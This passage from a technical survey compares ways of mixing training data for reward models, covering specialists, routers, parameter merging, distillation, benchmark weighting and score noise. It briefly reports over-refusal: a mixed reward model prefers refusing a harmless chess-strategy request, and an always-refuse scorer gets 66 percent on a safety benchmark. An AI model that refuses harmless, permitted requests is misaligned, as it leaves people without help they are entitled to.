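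A reward model can't learn from tests which of two working programs is better. Paul and colleagues therefore collected older and newer versions of files from GitHub that developers had changed for a single purpose, such as fixing a security flaw, and treated the newer version as preferred. They combined these pairs with test-labeled and synthetic ones into a set of more than 350,000. An 8B reward model trained on the whole set scored 91.8 on correctness, 83.7 on speed and 86.1 on readability, while a version trained only on the correctness pairs scored 90.3, 58.8 and 62.3.

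Some of the difference may come from the full set's larger size. Much of the benchmark also came from GitHub through the same process, which favors models trained on such pairs. Still, a 25-point gap on speed is too large to dismiss, and the other pairs didn't harm correctness. For code, the pairs most worth adding may be those that a verifier can't label.

### Do code and math pairs help or harm chat?

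CodeScaler comes closest to a direct test. Zhu and colleagues further trained finished general reward models of three sizes on code pairs only and compared their RM-Bench scores before and after.

| RM-Bench category | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 69.6 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 80.4 | 80.6 → 83.0 |
| Math | 71.4 → 74.7 | 73.6 → 79.0 | 75.0 → 79.9 |
| Code | 72.3 → 73.1 | 74.4 → 76.3 | 73.6 → 76.9 |
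| Safety | 92.9 → 93.1 | 95.7 → 95.8 | 96.5 → 96.4 |
| Hard comparisons | 54.5 → 61.5 | 64.4 → 69.2 | 67.0 → 71.8 |
| Easy comparisons | 92.8 → 91.7 | 92.1 → 92.9 | 91.8 → 92.5 |

Chat scores rose at every size and safety scores stayed the same, so there is no sign of negative transfer. Math improved more than code at every size. Scores also rose far more on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is the more elaborate one, than on the easy ones. The code pairs may therefore have helped chat by reducing the effect of style on the model's scores, even though it still gave higher scores to longer programs.

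The code pairs came after the general training, not alongside it, so this didn't test mixing. Zhu and colleagues also didn't train a comparison model on the same number of new chat pairs, so further training of any kind might have produced some of the gain. Code pairs are no substitute for chat pairs, since AceCodeRM, trained only on code pairs, scored 66.7 on chat.

The best evidence for math is an ablation by Jiao and colleagues, in which their reward model did worse on a general benchmark when trained without math pairs. This suggests that math pairs help with other tasks, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect on chat.

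General pairs can also help with code. Paul and colleagues first trained their reward models on more than 110,000 mostly general preference pairs and then on code. In a version without their extra loss terms, skipping the first stage lowered accuracy on correctness from 89.4 to 86.4. The first-stage pairs included some code, so the benefit may not come entirely from the general ones.

The results are different for policies. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B Qwen2.5 policy on math problems with a verifier and on chat prompts with a Skywork reward model. Policies trained on both domains at once did worse in each than policies trained on that domain alone. Even when math made up 90 percent of the prompts, the policy still did worse than the math-only one. Training on the domains one after the other didn't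 solve the problem. A policy trained on math and then chat scored 9.6 points below the chat-only policy on chat benchmarks.

Cai and colleagues found that the math and chat gradients often conflicted. Math training also made the policy's answers less varied, which left it less room to improve on chat. This loss of variety doesn't arise in a standard reward model, because it doesn't generate answers. Interference between math and chat in a policy is therefore not a good reason to remove math pairs from a reward model's training data.

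Removing math and code comparisons from the mixture does not avoid the problem of weighting. A developer who uses a verifier for math and a reward model for chat still has to choose how many prompts of each kind the policy sees and how large the two rewards are relative to each other. Cai and colleagues removed the conflicting parts of the gradients separately within each component of the network, which raised the average score over math, chat and instruction following by 4.5 points for Qwen and 4.3 for Llama compared with ordinary mixed training.

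## Is one reward model trained on everything better than several specialists?

Specialist reward models have usually beaten a mixed one on their own domains, but often by only a few points, and those leads depend on every prompt reaching the right specialist. The router, the rule or model that picks the specialist, can make mistakes. In the most direct recent experiment on generative reward models, the developers trained specialists and then a single model to imitate them. That model kept most of the specialists' skill and needed no router.

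Several designs fall between one mixed model and a set of separate ones. They set the balance between domains with something other than the training mixture, such as a small network that takes the prompt as input or a formula for averaging parameters.

### Stating the domain in the prompt

The smallest change to a mixed model is to state the domain in its input. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a single reward model for the InternLM2 chat models, trained on all the preference data with a different system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) for each kind. The reward model started from a chat model that could already follow instructions, so it could learn to apply different standards under different system prompts.

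A system prompt that identifies the domain helps most with sources the model couldn't otherwise tell apart. As in the earlier example of answer length, a model that knows the domain can learn a separate standard for each one, so the mixture weights matter less. However, someone has to pick the right system prompt each time the reward model is used, which is a routing decision. A developer could measure the benefit by training two models on the same pairs, one with the system prompts and one without.

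### Several scores and a gate

ArmoRM, the reward model that labeled the Magpie pairs, gives each answer 19 ratings and combines them differently for each prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, started from the Llama 3 8B reward model of *RLHF Workflow* and froze it. On top they trained a layer that predicts ratings such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, using absolute ratings from eight datasets. A small network called the gate then takes the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none negative, that add up to 1. The final score is

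score = Σₖ gₖ(prompt) × rₖ(prompt, answer)

where rₖ is the k-th rating and gₖ its weight. Most ratings rise with length, so the team first subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one, chosen to remove the correlation on UltraFeedback.

Suppose a detailed answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, and a cautious answer scores 0.3 and 0.9. If the gate gives safety a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2, the cautious answer wins by 0.78 to 0.50. With the weights reversed, the detailed answer wins by 0.80 to 0.42. A developer can therefore score answers to dangerous prompts strictly without being as strict on all other prompts.

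The weighting problem remains with the gate, because Wang and colleagues trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on ten preference datasets, and the proportions of those datasets affect what it learns. But retraining the gate after a change takes only a single GPU, because the rest of the model stays frozen.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it started from. Reasoning rose from 86.4 to 97.3 and Chat Hard from 65.1 to 76.8, while the easy Chat category fell from 99.4 to 96.9. Some of the gain may come from the second round of training rather than the gate. Comparing ArmoRM with a version that combines the same 19 ratings using fixed weights would show how much the gate adds.

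The gate also makes the model harder to inspect. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, can approximate ArmoRM's scoring with a single average direction in the network's representations. But the true direction changes with the prompt, so the average can be misleading.

### Merging parameters

Developers can also combine models by averaging their parameters. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, merged a general reward model with language models specialized in math or code. These specialists had learned to write solutions and had never trained on preference pairs. For the main layers of the network, the merged parameters are

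merged = λ × specialist language model + (1 − λ) × reward model

The final layer, which produces the score, comes from the reward model unchanged. Both models must start from the same pretrained model, since otherwise their parameters don't correspond.

Here λ is a mixture weight that the developer can change without retraining. Lin and colleagues used 0.35 for their main results and recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5. Their reward model was a 7B Llama 2 model trained on UltraFeedback.

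| Merged with | RewardBench math | RewardBench code | Chat Hard | Safety | GSM8K, best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2 | 78.9 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 35.3 |
| MetaMath | 79.6 | 85.7 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 40.7 |
| MAmmoTH, another math model | 85.2 | 84.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 40.5 |
| A code model | 71.8 | 84.3 | 45.6 | 43.9 | – |

Merging improved math and code scores a lot but lowered the Chat Hard score by up to three points. Merging in a math model gave the largest gain on RewardBench's code pairs, so merging may improve the general ability to follow careful reasoning as well as domain knowledge. Merging in both MAmmoTH and the code model, at weights of 0.2 each, kept the full math gain and most of the code gain.

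Merging had less effect on the answers the reward model selected than on its benchmark scores. For a Mistral reward model, the math merge raised the RewardBench math score from 55.0 to 85.0, but the accuracy of its best-of-16 picks on GSM8K rose only from 44.2 to 46.6. The code merge left best-of-16 accuracy on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, unchanged at 17.2.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model on the few math pairs they had set aside for choosing λ, which raised its RewardBench math score by only half a point. Merging is therefore a good option when a developer has almost no preference pairs in a domain but can get a specialist language model. But Lin and colleagues didn't test merging against a reward model trained on both UltraFeedback and a large set of math pairs, so their results don't show whether merging beats mixing in plenty of good pairs.

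### Separate reward models with a router

Full separation gives each domain its own reward model, so the domains don't need to be weighted against each other in a mixture. Llama 2 used two reward models this way and chose between them partly by tags on the prompts. A router can also send math prompts with known answers to a verifier.

*DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) reports some of the clearest interference between chat-like tasks. It used preference data for roleplay, chitchat and text creation, almost all of it in Chinese. Reward models trained on one category ranked 56.7, 54.3 and 58.1 percent of that category's test pairs correctly. A model trained on all three ranked only 52.0, 51.5 and 54.8 percent correctly, although its data included all of the specialists' training data.

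All these scores are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the specialists weren't good either. Annotators agreed on about 74 percent of comparisons. Quan's system used a model with only 1.8 billion parameters, and Anthropic found that small models were the most sensitive to the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

Splitting the task within a domain helped more than splitting the domains. For roleplay, Quan trained six adapters (small add-ons to the network) to score qualities such as empathy and richness of content, and then trained a network to combine them. This raised accuracy from 56 to 68 percent. A version with these adapters but no router came second among the methods compared.

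Namgoong, Jung and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains from routing in *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism*. They trained reward models from DeBERTa, a family of small language models, on five sources, repeating the runs with five random seeds. The table omits two sources that don't help compare the methods, because every model scored about 50 percent on one and over 99 percent on the other. OpenAssistant is a collection of answers written and ranked by volunteers.

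| Model | Parameters | HH-RLHF | SHP | OpenAssistant | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mixed model | 185M | 62.0 | 62.3 | 73.1 | 69.5 |
| One larger mixed model | 435M | 63.6 | 63.5 | 71.7 | 69.7 |
| Five specialists and a router | 1,110M | 63.3 | 64.2 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| Five adapters and a router on one model | 197M | 62.5 | 65.3 | 71.5 | 69.8 |

Namgoong and colleagues treat differences below 2 points as ties, and by that rule all the averages in the table are tied. But the specialists beat the mixed model of the same size by 1.3 points on HH-RLHF and 2.0 on SHP. These leads are several times the variation between seeds, so they are probably real. On OpenAssistant, which took the least training time of the five sources, the specialist had no advantage. On a small domain, a mixed model may gain as much from the other domains' data as it loses to interference.

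### Choosing among ready-made reward models

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) used four existing 7B reward models instead of training specialists, and an algorithm chose one for each batch of prompts. The chosen model scored the policy's answers, and the policy then trained on the resulting preference pairs.

The algorithm is a bandit, which learns from repeated trials which option works best while still testing the others. If c is a vector that summarizes the prompts in the batch, it picks the reward model k with the highest value of

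c·θₖ + α√(cᵀAₖ⁻¹c)

The first term estimates how well model k has worked on similar prompts. The second is larger for models the algorithm has rarely tried on such prompts, and α controls how much the algorithm explores. After each batch, the algorithm treats a lower training loss for the policy as a better result for the chosen reward model.

The scores below are averages for a Llama 3 8B policy on GSM8K and two question-answering benchmarks.

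| How the policy's pairs got their labels | Average |
|---|---|
| Bandit | 76.3 |
| Pairs on which the reward models agreed most | 75.4 |
| The single model with the best RewardBench score | 74.9 |
| A random model for each batch | 74.7 |
| A trained classifier as router | 74.6 |
| Average of all four scores | 73.7 |

Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier to route prompts to reward models, but it did no better than choosing a model at random. They trained it on RewardBench pairs, labeling each pair with the model that ranked it correctly by the widest margin. Margins depend on each model's scoring scale, so the classifier may have learned to favor models with widely spread scores. The result suggests that a router trained on a benchmark may not work on other prompts.

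The bandit's training signal also has a weakness, because a low loss means only that the reward model's preferences were easy for the policy to learn, and a consistent preference for longer answers would be easy to learn. The higher benchmark scores suggest this wasn't a serious problem here. Nguyen and colleagues did not include a reward model trained on the four models' combined data, so their result supports careful selection among existing models but provides little evidence about mixing their data.

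### Training specialists and combining them into one

Su and colleagues compared specialists with mixed training directly, then tried to combine the benefits of both. Their method, RM-OPD (October 2026), trains generative reward models that critique two answers at a time. The training data was 74,086 pairs, split almost equally between math, code and safety. From each of two 7B base models, they used GRPO to train three specialists, one per domain, and a mixed model on all the pairs. The reward depended on whether the final verdict was correct, with a penalty for bad formatting.

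They give two reasons why the mixed model might do worse. One is conflicting gradients. If λ is a domain's weight, g its gradient and η the learning rate, a training step changes the loss on domain e by about

−η × [λₑ‖gₑ‖² + Σ λ_d (gₑ · g_d)]

where the sum covers the other domains. Suppose two domains have weights of one half, gₑ has length 1, the other gradient has length 3, and their dot product is −1.5. The bracket is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the loss on domain e rises. The other reason is that a reward for the verdict alone can't distinguish a sound critique from a bad one that reached the right answer.

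In the second stage, a new model called the student learns from the specialists, called teachers. The student writes eight critiques of each pair in the batch. The program looks up the pair's domain and has the matching teacher compute how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's critique. The training signal for a token is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

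limited to between −10 and 10. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the signal is 1.10 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher's probability is 0.05, the signal is −1.39. The student therefore gets feedback on every step of its reasoning, in text that it wrote itself.

The teachers also receive written criteria for their domain, such as an instruction to work out a math problem before comparing the answers. The student doesn't see these criteria and has to learn them from the teachers' probabilities, so it doesn't need a domain label when in use. Adding the criteria raised average accuracy by 1.7 points and lengthened the average critique from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens.

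### Reweighting by token share

Equal numbers of prompts didn't give the three domains equal influence. Math critiques were much longer, so math supplied 63.28 percent of the tokens, code 21.96 percent and safety 14.76 percent. Su and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the signal on every token from domain d by

factor = α_d / β_d

where α_d is the share the developer wants and β_d is the domain's actual share of the tokens in the batch.

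Suppose a batch contains a math critique of 600 tokens, a code critique of 300 and a safety critique of 100, and the developer wants equal shares. The factors are 0.56 for math, 1.11 for code and 3.33 for safety, and multiplying each by its number of tokens gives about 333. At the shares measured in the experiment, the factors would be 0.53 for math, 1.52 for code and 2.26 for safety.

This corrects for length but doesn't equalize the gradients. If the student already matches its math teacher, the signals on math tokens are near zero, so math has little influence whatever its factor. The program also computes the factors separately for each batch of critiques. A batch with only math critiques gets a factor of 1, so the correction is incomplete unless every batch contains all three domains.

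The table gives average accuracy over four tests in each domain, for models built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The row for the specialists assumes perfect routing.

| Model | Math | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.7 | 62.9 | 59.9 | 65.5 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 81.8 | 71.8 | 75.2 | 76.2 |
| Three specialists | 86.9 | 74.1 | 76.4 | 79.1 |
| RM-OPD without reweighting | 86.1 | 70.4 | 76.1 | 77.55 |
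| RM-OPD | 86.0 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 79.49 |

Reweighting raised the code score by 3.4 points and the safety score by 2.5, and left the math score almost unchanged. It accounts for more than half of RM-OPD's lead over mixed reinforcement learning. Without it, RM-OPD scored lower than the mixed model on code. The baselines don't include mixed reinforcement learning with the same reweighting, which might have closed part of the gap with little extra effort.

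The size of the code gain is uncertain. Most of it comes from JudgeBench, a test for language model judges, where reweighting raised the code score from 58.9 to 68.5, a difference of seven questions out of 73. On the largest code test, with 8,866 comparisons, reweighting lowered the score by 0.15 points. Reweighting improved safety more consistently, raising scores on all four safety tests.

### How much of the gap is interference?

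The mixed model scored 5.2 points below the specialist in math, but interference between domains may explain less than half of that gap. When Su and colleagues ran the mixed setup with only math data, it scored 83.9, compared with the specialist's 86.9. The two scores should have matched, so the runs must have differed in settings, training length or luck. Adding code data then raised the math score to 84.7, and adding safety data lowered it to 81.8. Safety also conflicted with helpfulness in Anthropic's experiments.

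Safety training can distort a reward model's judgment, as in one example where a user asks for the best way of "destroying my opponent in chess". One answer refuses and praises sportsmanship, and the other gives brief advice on strategy. The mixed model chose the refusal, while the RM-OPD model recognized the request as harmless and chose the advice.

Results on the other base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, favor the specialists more. Over 16 tests, the specialists averaged 77.4, RM-OPD 75.4 and the mixed model 71.5. On the DeepSeek base, RM-OPD averaged 76.1 over the same tests, the specialists 75.1 and the mixed model 72.7. On the safety pairs in RMB, the original Qwen model scored 78.4 and the safety specialist 79.0, but the mixed model scored 72.2 and RM-OPD 73.9. The mixed model had trained on the same safety pairs as the specialist, so its lower score looks like negative transfer, and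 distillation recovered little of the loss.

RM-OPD also takes more compute than mixed training, because the developer trains three teachers before the student. Su and colleagues kept the data and base model the same in their comparison but didn't match the compute. A mixed model trained for as long as all four models together would be a stronger baseline.

Outside the three training domains, the results were mixed. On the normal chat comparisons in RM-Bench, RM-OPD scored 61.0, the original DeepSeek model 59.4 and the mixed model 58.1. RM-OPD also beat the mixed model by 5.3 points at picking the best of several pieces of creative writing in RMB and by 6.8 points on professional writing. But the mixed model did better on RMB's pairwise comparisons of creative writing, scoring 67.7 to RM-OPD's 65.0. None of the teachers had specialized in chat, so a developer who needs a general reward model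 would probably have to add a chat teacher.

### Matching the form of the judgment to the domain

A generative reward model can also handle domains differently by writing different kinds of judgment. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Mix-GRM, an 8B Qwen3 model, on 30,000 examples covering chat, code, math, safety and instruction following. It uses two kinds of judgment. In a "breadth" judgment, it compares the answers on many criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and tone. In a "depth" judgment, it solves the problem first and then checks the answers against its solution.

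The team used breadth judgments as training examples for tasks where the label records a preference, and depth judgments for tasks where one answer is correct. They fine-tuned the model on 9,000 of these examples, then trained it with GRPO on 21,000 pairs, rewarding correct verdicts. For comparison, they trained some models on only one form of judgment and others on ordinary unstructured judgments. The table gives average accuracy on the two kinds of task.

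| Judgments in training | Preference, fine-tuned | Correctness, fine-tuned | Preference, after GRPO | Correctness, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth only | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth only | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Matched to the task | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

After fine-tuning, the breadth-only model did better on preference tasks but worse at judging correctness, and the depth-only model did the reverse. After GRPO, the depth-only model no longer did worse on preference tasks, but the breadth-only model remained poor at judging correctness. The matched model did best throughout, without a router or separate specialists.

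The model used the intended form on 73 percent of test prompts after fine-tuning and on 95 percent after GRPO. The reward in GRPO depended only on the verdict, so the matching form evidently led to more correct verdicts. This is good evidence that a single mixed model can learn to choose the form of reasoning that suits each prompt. For developers, how a source's judgments are written can therefore matter as much as the source's weight.

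A reward model with a strong habit of judging by either depth or breadth can fail on prompts that need both. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks in Japanese about relations between Afghanistan and Pakistan. The more detailed answer is in English, but the preferred one is in Japanese. A depth judgment focused on the history and favored the English answer, while a breadth judgment identified that answer's language as wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn that Mix-GRM may be too rigid for tasks such as long research reports, which need both sound reasoning and good writing.

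### What separation costs

Routing errors can cancel a specialist's advantage. If a router sends a share a of a domain's prompts to the right specialist and the rest to a wrong one, it beats a mixed model only when

a > (mixed − wrong) / (right − wrong)

where the three terms are the accuracies of the mixed model, the wrong specialist and the right one. In Su and colleagues' experiments, the safety specialist scored 76.4 on safety, the mixed model 75.2 and a model trained only on math 56.3. If misrouted safety prompts go to the math model, the router has to be right about 94 percent of the time just to match the mixed model. Quan's categories were much more forgiving, because a roleplay prompt sent to the wrong specialist lost little compared with the pooled model.

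Some prompts have no single right specialist. A request for code that breaks into a network needs to be judged on both safety and code, and a router that picks one specialist leaves out the other's criteria. Su and colleagues list this as a limitation of RM-OPD, which sends each training prompt to one teacher. The student also copies a teacher's confident mistakes.

Averaging several specialists' scores for the same prompt can mislead when their scales differ. Suppose a code model scores two answers 8 and 2, and a safety model whose scores run from 0 to 1 gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The first answer has the higher average, 4.05 to 1.45, despite its very low safety score. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, averaging scores did worse than using the best single model, while selecting pairs by agreement in rankings did better. Using rankings or rescaling each model's scores by their spread on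 the same prompt avoids the problem. Best-of-N with one specialist per prompt doesn't require matching scales. In PPO, differences in scale between specialists add to the differences between prompts that a single reward model already has.

Separate models take more memory. Namgoong and colleagues' five specialists and router had six times as many parameters as the mixed model of the same type. Using adapters on a shared model reduced the excess to 6 percent, but switching between adapters slowed scoring. The router also took a third of the total training time. But adding a domain later requires only training a new specialist and retraining the router, while a mixed model would normally need retraining on everything.

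### When each design has won

Specialists have done best where the domain of each prompt was known and the domains conflicted, as safety and math did in Su and colleagues' experiments. Specializing has also helped small models, which have little capacity to learn conflicting standards. With larger models and compatible sources, training one model on the mixed data has worked well. Ai2, for example, combined the Tulu 3 and Skywork preference pairs and kept most of the strengths of both.

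The other designs suit particular situations. Merging helped reward models in domains with almost no preference pairs. A bandit helped when developers had several reward models and didn't know which was best for the task. ArmoRM's gate requires ratings for separate qualities, and it lets a developer adjust the balance between them with little compute.

For generative reward models, RM-OPD beat mixed training on both base models, so it is worth trying when a developer has the resources to train the specialists and wants to deploy only one model. A first step that takes less compute is to measure each domain's share of the tokens in the existing mixed run and correct it.

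## What happens when weights are tuned to benchmark category scores?

A developer who tunes a data mixture to maximize a benchmark average lets the benchmark's designers decide how much each domain matters. These averages are useful for identifying bad reward models but much less useful for ranking decent ones, whose scores often differ by less than the noise and which tend to produce similar policies under PPO.

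### An average is a set of domain weights

The original RewardBench score is

score = (Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + 0.5 × Prior Sets) / 4.5

Lambert and colleagues gave the older test sets, grouped as Prior Sets, half weight because they are noisy and lack clearly defined tasks. A one-point gain in Safety therefore adds 0.22 points to the score, and a one-point gain in Prior Sets adds 0.11.

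The formula can break down the lead of the Tulu 2.5 reward models trained on the six-source mix over those trained on UltraFeedback alone. Each entry below is the number of points a category added to that lead.

| Category | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | +5.1 | −0.4 |
| Chat Hard | +2.6 | −1.8 |
| Safety | +7.5 | +4.4 |
| Reasoning | +2.9 | −2.0 |
| Prior Sets | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Total, before rounding | +18.8 | +0.3 |

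Safety accounted for 40 percent of the 13B gain. At 70B the two models tied only because Safety has a weight of 1. With a weight of 0.5, the UltraFeedback model would lead 74.8 to 72.7, and with a weight of 2, the mix model would lead 75.6 to 71.8. Either weight could be reasonable, depending on whether the policy is already safe.

The categories also have internal weights. Safety has 490 pairs in which the refusal is the better answer and 250 in which it is the worse one, and every pair counts equally. A reward model that always preferred refusals would therefore score 66 percent, more than either UltraFeedback model in the table. Reasoning has 984 code pairs and 447 math pairs, but Lambert and colleagues raised the weight of the math pairs so that each skill makes up half of the category. When their 70B mix model did badly on Reasoning, Ivison and colleagues suspected noisy code data, because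 most of the category is code. But if they used the standard formula, math counted as much as code.

RewardBench 2 averages its six domains equally, although Ties has 102 questions and Focus has 495. One Ties question therefore counts nearly five times as much as one Focus question. This weighting determines which of the two best small reward models that Malik and colleagues trained scores higher. The one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct averages 73.3 and the one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averages 72.8. If every question counted equally, the Llama model would lead by 78.7 to 75.5, because it is better at Safety and Focus, two of the largest domains.

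### How noisy are the category scores?

If a reward model gets a proportion p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table applies this formula to RewardBench 2 at typical scores. The Ties category has a more complicated scoring rule, so its figure is only a rough guide.

| Domain | Questions | Assumed score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | 90 | 1.3 |
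| Factuality | 475 | 73 | 2.0 |
| Safety | 450 | 88 | 1.5 |
| Math | 183 | 65 | 3.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 40 | 3.9 |
| Ties | 102 | 60 | 4.9 |

The standard error of the six-domain average is about 1.3 points. Math, instruction following and Ties contain a quarter of the questions but account for 86 percent of the average's variance.

Comparing two models question by question reduces the noise, because many of the same questions are easy or hard for both. Suppose two models each get 65 percent of the 183 math questions right, and 20 questions are answered correctly by only one of them. The standard error of the difference is then √20/183, or 2.4 points, compared with 5.0 if their errors were independent. Published tables rarely include the question-level results this comparison requires.

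Swings of several points are common in the small domains. When Malik and colleagues trained on the Tulu data at their lowest learning rate, the instruction-following score was 41.2 after two passes and 31.9 after three, a difference of 15 questions. The overall average only went from 60.1 to 60.0. (The column headings in the table of these runs are in the wrong order, but the scores can be matched to the domains using another table in the paper.) Much of the drop in instruction following could be chance, but a developer watching only that score might conclude that the third pass had done serious damage.

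### Why the best of many runs looks too good

If a developer trains ten reward models on ten equally good mixtures, and random variation in each score has a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points above the true value on average. With 20 models the excess is 1.9 points, and with 120, the number Malik and colleagues trained, it is about 2.6.

Usually some of the differences are real. If the mixtures' true scores also have a standard deviation of one point, about half of the winner's lead over the average will disappear on a fresh test. In general the expected surviving share is

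variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of the noise)

As the search narrows to similar mixtures, their true quality varies less but the noise in their benchmark scores stays the same, so late rounds of tuning mostly select mixtures that scored well by chance. An algorithm that tries hundreds of weightings has the same problem on a larger scale.

Liu and colleagues trained a 27B reward model on the Skywork pairs with eight loss functions and compared the results on RewardBench. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss scored highest at 93.8, followed by two variants at 93.7 and 93.6. The 93.6 variant gives more weight to pairs the model finds hard. It trailed Bradley–Terry only because of the Chat category, where it got about five fewer of the 358 questions right. Bradley–Terry is still a sensible default, but this experiment can't show that it is better than the runners-up.

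### Scores and best-of-N

Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven benchmarks, including tests of math, code and factual knowledge. The reward models' average results correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores, so the scores account for about three-quarters (0.87² ≈ 0.76) of the variation in those results.

That figure is probably too optimistic for a developer choosing between good mixtures. The 113 models covered a wide range of quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. For nine decent reward models whose individual results the paper lists, the correlation with best-of-16 works out at 0.72, and it falls to 0.35 without the weakest. The answers also came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which Malik and colleagues chose because its answers vary in quality. They tried stronger policies, but more of the 16 answers were correct, so the reward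 model's choice among them mattered less.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* describes a similar case in which high correlation did not make benchmarks reliable for choosing the top models. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models and tested whether the chat models' scores on common benchmarks predicted the reward models' RewardBench scores. Several benchmarks had correlations of 0.8 or more, but their top few models overlapped little with RewardBench's, since a benchmark can separate stronger models from weaker ones overall without ranking the strongest correctly.

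The domains of RewardBench 2 also differ in how well they predict best-of-16 results. Factuality had the strongest correlation, and the math domain predicted results on math and code well. Focus and Ties together make up a third of the average but had weaker correlations, because none of the seven benchmarks directly tests the skills they measure.

This helps explain why the Skywork pairs beat the Tulu pairs on RewardBench 2 but did worse at selecting answers. When the reward models were trained from Tulu 3 8B SFT for one pass over the data, Skywork led by 5.5 points on the benchmark. Focus added 3.8 points to that lead and Safety added 2.1, while Skywork's weaker Factuality score reduced it by 1.2. A developer building a reward model for best-of-N on these tasks should have given Factuality more weight and Focus less.

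### Scores and PPO

For PPO, Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy against 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 before this training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three low scorers, a group that includes models trained on flipped labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
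| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two trained only on Skywork pairs | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Among the nine well-matched reward models, those with higher benchmark scores did not produce visibly better policies. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6, the second-lowest of the nine, while the highest score was 68.5 according to the paper's text. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, which may hide some differences, since the results would not show whether a reward model made the policy worse late in training.

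The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72 over all 17 models, but it drops to 0.21 without the reward model that scored 6.1.

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best of the 17 at selecting answers, but the policy trained against it reached only 54.5, barely above its starting point. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's base, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had gone through different chat training from the policy. The gap remained when they changed the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The Skywork-only models, whose mismatch was in the prompts, also did worse than the matched ones. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

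A mismatched base doesn't always do this much harm. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the best of four reward models for training a Qwen policy was built on Llama, and it raised the policy's average on chat benchmarks from 40.0 to 52.3. That reward model had far better training data, which may have outweighed the mismatch, and the chat benchmarks measure something different from Malik and colleagues' tests.

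### Overfitting to the first RewardBench

The leading models on RewardBench score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2. Most of this drop probably reflects harder questions and three wrong answers per question instead of one, though it is sometimes taken as proof of overfitting. GPT-4o, used as a judge, fell from 86.7 to 64.9, and the 8B Skywork reward model fell by about the same amount, from 93.1 to 71.8.

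Changes in ranking are better evidence of overfitting. The same Skywork model ranked above GPT-4o on RewardBench but below it on RM-Bench, where it scored 64.7 and GPT-4o scored 73.1. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench were less closely correlated for other developers' models than for their own, and suggest that developers may have tuned their models to version 1. However, Malik and colleagues' own models may have varied more in quality, which would raise their correlation even if no developer had overfitted.

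This kind of overfitting can happen without anyone training on the test questions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. When developers copy whatever scored well last time, they select for the benchmark's quirks along with real quality. One such quirk, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), is that GPT-4 chose the correct answers for some Chat Hard prompts, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. The paper drops RewardBench for this and other reasons, including that the best models already scored above 95 percent.

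Developers would have chosen different data if they had used a different benchmark. Of the 39 reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that were each trained on a single dataset, a different one scored highest on each of the seven benchmarks. PPE in the table is a pair of tests, one based on human votes and the other on answers that can be checked.

| Benchmark | Best single dataset | Its average over all seven |
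|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Infinity-Preference | 67.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | OLMo 2 1B preference mix | 69.4 |
| PPE, human preference | Chatbot Arena, 100K votes | 61.7 |
| PPE, correctness | UltraInteract | 63.5 |
| RMB | COIG-P | 68.3 |
| RM-Bench | *RLHF Workflow* group's 80K pairs with safety | 68.9 |
| JudgeBench | Tulu 2.5 preference data | 67.1 |

Infinity-Preference, the top-scoring dataset on RewardBench, ranks 16th of 39 on RewardBench 2. Some of these wins are narrow and could be luck, but the Chatbot Arena data would be a poor choice for a general reward model whether or not its win was luck.

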